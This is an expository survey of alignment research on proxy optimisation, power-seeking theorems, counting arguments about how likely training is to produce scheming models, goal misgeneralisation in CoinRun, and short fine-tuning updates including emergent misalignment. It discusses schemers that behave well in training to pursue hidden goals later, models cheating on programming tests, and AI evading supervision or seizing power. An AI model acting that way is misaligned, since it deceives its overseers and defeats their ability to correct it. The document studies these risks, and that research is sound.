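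In a larger world, a single error matters less at first. Suppose people's values for the 2²⁰ settings of twenty switches are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the agent is wrong only about the worst setting, which it rates 1. Starting from equal probabilities, the Boltzmann rule then gives the following results.

| *k* | KL divergence | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
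| 10 | 1.9 bits | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 bits | 0.39 |
| 10,000,000 | 20.0 bits | less than 0.0001 |

These values are catastrophic by Cross and colleagues' definition, yet an agent that stops at 8.5 bits achieves almost everything people could want. The danger begins only when the agent has enough power to pick out one setting in a million. However, the designers would have to know when to stop, and they couldn't tell from the agent's own score, which keeps rising throughout the table.

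Limiting an AI's power also limits what it can do for people. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI should keep learning what people want after deployment. The designer could give feedback while watching it act, and the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up evidence from its surroundings. They leave the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe for future work.

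Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already analysed a model in which people can replace the robot's proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. They proved that if the robot might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, but that if it wastes nothing, people can guarantee an improvement over a short distance. They do this by choosing a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the recommendation system, these are initially revenue and engagement quality, which both start at 1. Once all four attributes reach 5, none matters more than another, so people should stop the system there, with a total value of 20.

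They also describe a way to reach the best possible state. At each step, the proxy includes the attributes that matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and the robot leaves all the others unchanged. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, when they used a proxy because they couldn't. Keeping the other attributes unchanged is also hard if nobody can measure them.

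Neth considers a less demanding approach, in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things get worse, and look for a better one. This doesn't guarantee the best state, or even any improvement, but people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. That can be difficult too, since harm may appear late or have some other cause. The approach also depends on the AI letting people switch it off, and on the world changing slowly enough for them to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also holds only if the robot can't change the world very much between checks.

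## Whether counting possible goals gives a probability (2021–2026)

The theorems about proxies show that a harmful objective can pass a strict test, but not how likely a developer is to end up with one. Some researchers have tried to estimate this probability by counting possible goals. They argue that if far more goals lead to bad behaviour than to good, an AI whose goal we know nothing about probably has a bad one. Researchers disagree about whether a count can support that conclusion.

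### Most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave this idea its best-known mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner reaches a junction. If it turns left, it switches off for good. If it turns right, it can settle in the kitchen or the study. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so only where it ends up matters. We can assign three different rewards, such as 0, 1 and 5, to the three places in six ways.

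| Off | Kitchen | Study | Best turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | right |

Turning right is best in four of the six assignments. Even without the table, we could have predicted that right would be best at least as often as left. Whenever left is best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "kitchen" makes right best, so each assignment that favours left can be paired with one that favours right. The assignments where the study has the highest reward also favour right, and they are not in any of these pairs.

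Turner and colleagues also define "most" this way. They start from any reward function and consider every way to reassign its rewards to different states. Most reward functions favour right over left if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these versions strictly favour right as strictly favour left. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

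Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as the average reward it could obtain from its position across many possible reward functions. If each destination's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible destination can expect 1/2, an agent with two can expect 2/3, and an agent with nine can expect 9/10. Keeping options open usually gives an agent more power, but there are exceptions. A position can have a high average because it offers very high rewards under a few reward functions, even though most reward functions give higher rewards elsewhere.

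The count weights every version of a reward function equally, however likely anyone is to use it. Suppose the makers of the vacuum cleaner want it to switch off once the floor is clean, and nine times in ten they succeed in giving "off" the highest reward. The robot will then turn left nine times in ten, even though four versions favour turning right and only two favour turning left. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that people are more likely to write some reward functions than others, and that designers usually try to write good ones, but said it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expected, but did not prove, that the main conclusions would extend further.

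### Many reasons to behave well

An AI can also do what its makers want for reasons they wouldn't like. A model is deceptively aligned, or a schemer, if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger points out that we can't use behaviour during training to tell a schemer from a model that wants what its makers want. He therefore asks which is more likely to come out of training.

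He borrows an analogy about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and he studies it to find out. The philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God is a good bet, follows it because he expects punishment otherwise. There is only one way to want exactly what God wants and a few ways to want to obey the Bible, but Pascal could care about anything in the long run and still conclude that he should obey it.

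Hubinger then imagines a model with a picture of the world, a method of finding plans, and a goal. He assumes training is so demanding that any successful model needs much the same picture and method, so the models differ mainly in their goals. A model like Jesus has to contain a full description of what its makers want, while a model like Luther needs an accurate pointer to that description. A model like Pascal only needs a simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out that it should cooperate for now. If the makers want something complicated, the Pascal-like schemer may therefore take the fewest bits to specify.

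The schemer needs more computation, since it has to reason from wanting coins to behaving well. Hubinger saw some hope in this, because a training method that favoured fast models would make schemers less likely. But he expected developers to avoid such methods. In one translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

All this assumes that training reaches much the same simple solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger also expected scheming if the path affects the result. If a model already wants coins and understands how its makers are training it, it needs only a small change to start caring about coins in the distant future. It then has a reason to use everything it knows about what its makers want, so its performance improves at once.

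Hubinger described the makers as being some number of bits "underwater". If schemers are 1,024 times as likely as models with the right goal, the makers need 10 bits of steering, which they might get from something as simple as combining several models. If they are 10,000 bits underwater, the default probability of the right goal has about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point, and they might have to change training fundamentally. Hubinger didn't know how many bits were needed, but he guessed that schemers were the default.

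### A network that learned to add

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that similar reasoning would have wrongly predicted that trained neural networks nearly always overfit, meaning that they match their training data but fail on new examples. Counting leads to this prediction because there are far more ways to overfit than to learn the right rule.

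They give the example of a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits all the examples can still give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 pairs. If we chose one of these functions at random, getting even half of the remaining answers right would be a result of about 614 million bits. Yet networks trained on this problem generalise to new pairs.

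Counting would also lead one to expect wider networks to generalise worse, because they can represent more functions that fail on new data, but they usually generalise better. Networks generalise even though bad solutions are available. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and many were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

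This is a convincing objection to counting functions. It is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers, because a schemer doesn't have to fail on new examples. It could learn addition, physics and its makers' wishes, and use them all to pursue its own goal. Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope were criticising, replied that a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so a preference for generalisation doesn't obviously count against it.

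### Three answers about one circle

Belrose and Pope think the underlying mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. The principle works for dice, but only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. It also gives no rule for dividing up the possibilities. If we divide them into an event happening and not happening, every event has a probability of 1/2.

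A paradox named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows how much the division can matter. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than the triangle's sides whenever it passes within half a radius of the centre. The probability that a random chord does this depends on what "random" means.

| What we choose at random | When the chord is longer | Probability | Bits |
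|---|---|---|---|
| Its two ends, anywhere on the circle | One end falls on the third of the circle opposite the other | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Its distance from the centre, along a radius | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 | 1 |
| Its midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | The midpoint falls in a smaller circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 | 2 |

Each row treats one description of the chord as equally likely to take any value, but the question doesn't specify which description to use. It has an answer once we know how someone draws the chord. The probability is 1/3 if they spin a pointer twice and join the two places where it stops, and 1/4 if they drop a pin at random inside the circle and make that point the chord's midpoint.

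The vacuum cleaner example has the same problem. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can face any of four directions when it switches off, and we list these as four separate states. There are now four off states and only two rooms, so turning left is best for two-thirds of the reassigned rewards. The theorem is still correct, but it takes the list of states as given.

Someone could defend counting by arguing that goals are more fundamental than behaviour. If an AI had a slot that could hold any goal, perhaps we could apply the principle of indifference to what goes in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, because a network that can pursue only one goal usually takes fewer resources to build than one that could pursue any goal. They see descriptions of an AI's goals as just summaries of patterns in its behaviour.

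They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. We might say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But they think that if it had vastly more plans to choose from, it would pick one that exploits a quirk of the classifier, such as a plan to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They see no reason to expect it to pick a plan that involves blackmailing the hospital's managers.

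The example shows that a system needn't share the simple objective of one of its components. But it is less convincing for an AI that makes its own plans and can predict their consequences accurately. Carlsmith pointed out that goals do explain some human behaviour. Someone might book a flight to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will take them.

### Giving short programs more weight

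Hubinger agreed that nobody should count functions. Turner reports in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that Hubinger said he had always meant to count the settings of a network's parameters, or to use the Solomonoff prior, which gives longer programs less weight.

For example, suppose a computer has 100 bits of memory, runs the program at the start of its memory and ignores whatever comes after it. A 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ memory settings run that program. A 60-bit program leaves 40 bits free, so 2⁴⁰ settings run it. If we fill the memory at random, we are about a trillion times as likely to get the 20-bit program as the 60-bit one.

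A count weighted by simplicity correctly predicts that a network will learn to add, because instructions for addition take only a few lines, while listing an arbitrary answer for each of the 100 million pairs takes about 179 megabytes. The overfitting example therefore doesn't refute this kind of count.

It is much less clear that such a count favours schemers. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post compared a program containing "the goal is helpfulness" with one containing only "the goal is", which then uses whatever comes next in memory. The second program is shorter, and nearly all the goals it might end up with would be bad. But a schemer also needs whatever makes it care about the distant future and pretend to cooperate in training. The following figures are invented, and assume that any goal would lead a model with these features to scheme.

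| Bits to specify what the makers want | Extra bits needed for scheming | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | Scheming is 262,144 times as likely |
| 30 | 40 | The right goal is 1,024 times as likely |
| 5 | 12 | The right goal is 128 times as likely |

People who expect scheming think it requires few extra bits. The same commenter argued that discussing a powerful AI already assumes that it can plan far ahead and deceive people, so we shouldn't count those abilities again. Other readers think the right goal may take few bits to specify. A schemer needs to know what its makers want in order to please them, so a model with the right goal could use the same knowledge, and its goal would only have to refer to that knowledge.

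Hubinger had anticipated this reply and argued that an accurate pointer is hard to learn. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it will follow a person if it sees one first. Developers could give a model examples that separate the right target from the wrong ones, but they would still have to find and correct each mistake. Nobody has measured the number of bits on either side for a real model.

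Turner thinks this lack of measurement is the main problem. He thinks the Solomonoff prior has nothing to do with neural networks, and he doesn't see how Hubinger can count parameter settings when Hubinger agrees that nobody understands them well enough. To recover the argument, someone would need to estimate how much of the parameter space leads to scheming. Turner thinks anyone who could do this could probably also make fundamental advances in deep learning theory.

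Turner applied the criticism to his own work. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* as one of his two papers on them. He regretted spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems, because he no longer believed that reinforcement learning typically produces systems that seek to maximise reward. The proofs still hold, but this objection makes them less relevant to the systems developers train.

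His conclusion was also narrower than his title suggests. He argued that counting gives almost no reason to expect a schemer if developers only train a language model on text and then lightly adjust it with human feedback. When a reader asked about AIs trained for a very long time to achieve results in rich environments, Turner agreed that such training could be a very bad idea, since training for agency may well produce it, but he didn't think disaster was the obvious default.

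### What we can infer from ignorance

Carlsmith's own version of the argument, which he calls a "hazy counting argument", is looser. He says there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so he gives scheming substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids them all. He admits that it isn't especially principled. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning could apply to overfitting.

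In reply, Carlsmith imagined that we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give "Chinese" a high probability. If we then learned that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we would see that a count would have misled us about his leisure, but we would learn little about where he ate. If we learned that he loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, however, that could easily outweigh the number of restaurants.

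On this view, overfitting was a reasonable worry before anyone had seen how well networks generalise. Another reader pointed out that people had to work to find techniques that prevent overfitting, and nobody yet knows whether the same will be true of scheming. Carlsmith's argument gives us a reason to take scheming seriously while we know little about training, but it can't support a precise probability. He agreed that good evidence about what training favours would matter much more than counting possible goals.

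In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out what we can predict about an agent if we know almost nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and treats its utility function as random. He also assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. The swapping assumption resembles Turner and colleagues' reassigned rewards, but Tarsney's results apply to any finite decision tree and don't require a reward at each step.

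He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve on each of the second's lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

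These results assume that an agent can gain options without losing any. Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, which is one reason Gallow didn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, so that one position can count as more powerful than another even if they lead to different outcomes. In one version, random agents are still more likely to choose greater power.

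But Tarsney proves that no such comparison can rank every pair of positions. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
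| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent wants the power to avoid the worst outcomes if it is easy to please, or the power to pursue the best if it is hard to please. We can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing which type is more common, and we can't infer that from Tarsney's assumptions about ignorance.

The prediction is stronger for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every goal would then give the agent a reason to seek that power, unless seeking it has serious downsides or the agent already expects a good result. If future AIs instead have to compete in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power, the results may be of little use for predicting what they will do. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth, but he doesn't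 argue that real AIs will have random goals or that their power would necessarily leave people worse off.

### Looking at the process instead

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for doom to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists calculate that a random string of amino acids would almost never make a working protein, and conclude that proteins couldn't have evolved. But evolution keeps mutations that work and builds on them, rather than assembling each protein from scratch. For example, the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% similar. Gyges argues that AI developers also start from what they already have and train on data that comes mostly from people, so it is misleading to picture them drawing a mind at random.

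Evolution can improve proteins because organisms with badly broken ones tend to die. By contrast, training can remove bad goals in a similar way only if they worsen performance, and Hubinger worries that a schemer's goal wouldn't. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but disputes the claim that disaster is close to inevitable.

In a 2026 forum discussion, a defender of counting argued that how we divide up the possible goals doesn't matter much here, because friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space we didn't design to favour them. A critic replied that this just counts ways of counting. The critic added that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet evolution often produces legs. We need to know how hard it is to build a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill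 people, and we can't learn that from the size of the space.

Both sides agree that the prior should follow the process that produces the AI, but they disagree about what we know of that process. Belrose and Pope think the evidence already counts against scheming, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on subtle signs that it could get away with it. They put the probability that future AIs will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of counting arguments isn't enough to support so low a figure, and their case about what training favours is brief.

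Hubinger thinks we know that training favours simple solutions, and he expects a schemer's goal to be simple. He cites research that compared ordinary training with drawing a network's parameters at random until it fits the data. The two methods reached particular solutions with fairly similar probabilities. If this holds for the largest models, counting parameter settings would make sense in principle, but someone would still have to do the count. Turner thinks we don't yet understand training well enough to make such a prediction.

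In the 2026 discussion, the defender of counting gave a rough example of how training might change the estimate. A superintelligent neural network with random parameters might have a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly, so a friendly one would need about 33,000 bits of steering. Starting from a model trained on human data might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to perhaps 50%, leaving one bit of steering still needed. The defender said these were the first numbers that came to mind, and agreed that the final estimate depends almost entirely on judging what training does. Someone who began with 1 in 10⁹⁹ but agreed about where training leads would also finish at 50%.

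## How much training must add to a pretrained model (2022–2026)

If a model trained on human data has a 20% chance of being friendly, as the defender of counting guessed, developers need to add only about 2.3 bits of steering. Nobody has measured that chance, but several experiments bear on it. A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further, usually on far less data, to follow instructions or solve problems. How much this later training must add depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

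A model may have three properties that are easy to confuse. It may represent what people want, so that someone can get accurate answers about it from the model. It may act on what people want, and it may keep doing so in conditions unlike those in training. Similarly, a learner driver can know the speed limit without keeping to it, or keep to it during the driving test but not on an empty road at night.

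### What GPT-4's answers showed

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. Others had already said that language models turned out to understand common sense. MIRI's researchers had replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to care about them.

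Barnett accepted this but thought it left out another problem, which MIRI had called value identification. Solving it means producing a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands values doesn't provide one, because it might lie or say nothing. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close, since people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Such a function wouldn't make an AI care about the answers, but developers could put it into the AI's goal. On this view, the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them from data, because programmers can't write them out.

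Yudkowsky replied that he had always been talking about an AI's preferences, not its ability to predict what people approve of. He thought developers had no reliable way to put anything into an AI's preferences, and that putting in something complicated was harder and more dangerous than putting in a single bit. He compared better predictions to smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but still wouldn't work with them. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

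Another participant restated the dispute in terms of bits. If values are complex, an AI is unlikely to end up caring about them by chance, but a short piece of code can now ask GPT-4 what is good, so pointing to roughly human values takes very few bits. A sceptic replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a stranger on the phone doesn't know what the AI knows and can't keep up with it, while an AI could consult its own knowledge of human values at every step. But the sceptic is right that the usefulness of a short pointer depends on what it points to.

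Soares thought that answering ethical questions as well as most people do was too low a standard. He thought the hard part was singling out something that stays good when a superintelligent AI optimises it. He agreed that the best approach was probably indirect, such as telling the AI to do what careful people would choose after long reflection. But he expected a much worse result from pointing to a language model's picture of those people, because small flaws in the picture would lead to large differences in what the pictured people ended up choosing. Cross and colleagues' narrow spikes illustrate this worry, since a judge can score nearly every outcome correctly and still give its highest score to a terrible one.

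A better understanding of the world also makes wrong goals easier to specify. Suppose that with a crude understanding, the right goal takes 210 bits to specify and a wrong one takes 200, and that with a good understanding they take 30 and 20. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the wrong goal is 1,024 times as likely in both cases.

Barnett seems right that one part of the problem now looks easier than it did when people imagined writing values out by hand. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early. But GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence of what would happen if a powerful optimiser searched for whatever GPT-4 rates highest.

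### Plenty of information, few ways to use it

Information about what people want is easy to find. Almost any web page or camera footage contains some. In a separate discussion, two participants disagreed about whether developers really have this information if they can't use it to select a system. One said that a bit of information is the ability to halve a set of possibilities, so anything that doesn't narrow the set isn't information about it. The other replied that a channel's capacity limits what people can achieve with it but doesn't guarantee that they will achieve anything. For example, two people who speak different languages won't understand each other even over a perfect phone line.

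The delivery robot fits the second view. Suppose the factory has hours of recordings of the customer naming her building. The recordings contain the 2 bits needed for a good delivery, but if the robot has no switches, it still reaches the right building only one time in four. AI developers likewise need a way to turn what they know about people into a change in the system, and their main way is training.

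One defender of MIRI's position argued that training works much better on beliefs than on preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make mistakes in medicine too, whereas an AI with the wrong preferences can be excellent at both. A critic replied that developers can also correct preferences, by rewarding good conduct just as they reward correct answers. The defender answered that rewarding good conduct wouldn't remove a schemer.

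### The agent that went right

An agent can behave well in training and still have learned the wrong goal, even if it isn't scheming. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

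Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but its behaviour served a goal its makers hadn't intended.

An agent can seem partly successful even when a much simpler program does almost as well. In an experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in about 55.5%.

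Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. The agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and more varied levels helped further. We estimate that an agent that ignored the coin would lose less than 1% of the available reward, assuming it still hit the coin in about 55% of the varied levels and so missed it in 45% of that 2%. The varied levels were enough to change which goal the agent learned, even though many odder rules would also have fitted them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

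Other habits were harder to change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Another agent had learned to reach a yellow line, but its training gave it no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered. When it was offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

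The value of training data therefore depends on whether it separates the intended goal from the one the agent would otherwise learn. A million more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have helped separate them. The experimenters knew which two goals they needed to separate, but developers of a general-purpose AI may not know which wrong goal to test for.

### A few hundred bytes

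Unlike CoinRun agents, which start with no knowledge of coins, a pretrained language model has already learned from much of what people have written about following instructions. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples to produce LIMA, which followed instructions well. Their superficial alignment hypothesis was that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with people. Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving as training examples are added, well beyond the first few, and that nobody had defined "superficial".

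Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure what must be added to a pretrained model as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the pretrained model, which doesn't count towards its length. It might contain compressed training examples, a list of changes to the model's parameters, or a compressed prompt. Nobody can calculate the shortest length, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit.

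| Model and task | Score before | Length of program | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, school mathematics | at most 29.6% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, school mathematics | at most 29.6% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, English to French (BLEU score) | 22.6 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 |

The first few hundred bytes bring most of the improvement in mathematics. Making the program about 275 times as long adds only six more points. Pretraining makes such short programs possible. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from an Olmo3-7B with random parameters, no program they tried got above 1.1% on the mathematics test, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. The last few points can still require a much longer program. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed one of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score.

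Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adapting a model with 7.6 billion parameters by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number controls how far many of the model's parameters shift in a pattern fixed in advance. The model scored 91% on the same mathematics test when trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and 83% when trained to imitate worked solutions. Morris and colleagues think this is because a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, while a reward carries only a little information, all of it about whether the answer was right.

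The size of the gain is less clear. The paper's main comparison gives a score of 76% before this training, but a table that takes its baseline from other researchers gives 88.2%. Training 13 numbers may therefore have improved the score by 15 points or by less than 4. Across six mathematics tests, it raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter. The model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions after pretraining, and it may have seen similar problems before.

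A short update can take a lot of computation to find. In the experiment on school mathematics, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem each time. Marking every attempt right or wrong supplies up to 90,000 bits of feedback, though the resulting update fits into 208 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise measure the length of the final program but not the search for it. Reaching a good score could also take far fewer than 4,358 bits of steering, because many other programs of that length might work equally well.

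These tasks measure ability, and they have correct answers or rules that a computer can check. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that they "adapt" models to tasks, to avoid confusion with alignment in the AI safety sense. Their upper bounds don't conflict with Marklund and colleagues' lower bounds on the information in a safe objective, because a model can do school mathematics without choosing what happens to the world.

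### What a short update can guarantee

Short updates do have one useful property for safety. A long update could contain the answers to the training problems, so a high training score might mean little. A short one has no room for them. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to calculate how well a model must do, with 95% confidence, on problems it hasn't seen. If an update takes *C* bits to describe and the training set has *m* problems, then, leaving out some smaller terms,

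guaranteed accuracy ≈ accuracy on training problems − √(*C* × ln 2 / 2*m*).

The mathematics data had 456,285 problems. An update of 5,000 bits would lower the guarantee by about 6 percentage points, and an update of 5 million bits would lower it by about 195 points, leaving no guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues trained a model with a large update, then trained a second copy to imitate it using a much smaller update. The second copy kept 84–97% of the first model's performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

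This is strong evidence that a short update can teach a model more than the training examples, but the guarantee holds only if new problems come from the same source as the old ones. To get a guarantee for a different source, developers need marked examples from it. The CoinRun agent, for example, did well on new levels with the coin at the right-hand end. A guarantee for such levels could have been correct, but it wouldn't have covered levels with the coin anywhere else. Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 4 billion parameters, and they don't know whether such short updates would work as well on much larger models.

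### Small changes in the wrong direction

A small update can bring out bad behaviour as well as abilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on a small, narrow dataset in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

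Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code presented as educational. Neither had this effect, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the change, and the apparent reason for writing it seems to matter. One possible explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of assistant, including some that harm their users, and that the examples make it more likely to imitate the harmful ones.

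This could happen quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a helpful assistant starts out 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and that the malicious one is twice as likely to produce each training example. If training worked like Bayesian updating, which it doesn't exactly, ten examples would make the two about equally likely, and twenty would make the malicious one about 1,000 times as likely. The amount of data doesn't measure how safe a change is. A few varied levels corrected the CoinRun agent, while a narrow dataset made language models less safe.

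### Options that training never offered

A far more capable AI would face choices that no system in these experiments faced. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes an AI that could replace people with puppets that praise it. Training can't directly reward an AI for refusing an option that never comes up in training.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, argues that following instructions might carry over even to situations like this. Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in programming and in other languages. The reply attributes this to pretraining, which has already taught models the concept of following instructions, so they need little further data. This is a good reason to expect some generalisation, but having a chance to take over the world differs from answering questions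 in English far more than answering questions in French does.

The reply therefore suggests moving in small steps. Developers would first build an AI they could trust with research tasks they can check. That AI would help build a slightly more capable one, and so on, so that no system would have to align another far beyond its own abilities. A critic objected that models still cheat on hour-long programming tasks, where automatic tests can catch them. It is much harder to check whether a change to an AI will make it more obedient or just better at avoiding supervision.

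The plan also depends on whether errors build up. If each of twenty steps has a 99% chance of preserving what people intended, all twenty succeed about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 36%. The hope behind the reply is that a partly reliable AI will make its successor more reliable, so that later steps repair earlier mistakes. None of the experiments with small updates tests whether errors build up or get repaired.

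*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers a related fear, that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn rewards, and that these lead to catastrophe once an AI is more powerful or meets unfamiliar conditions. The essay presents the concern as serious, but less worrying than Yudkowsky thinks. The CoinRun agent's strange drive was very simple, and its makers could correct it by adding the unfamiliar condition to a few training levels. But developers can't safely give a powerful AI a real chance to take over in 2% of its training. If they simulate one and the AI recognises the simulation, its behaviour may not show what it would do with a real chance.
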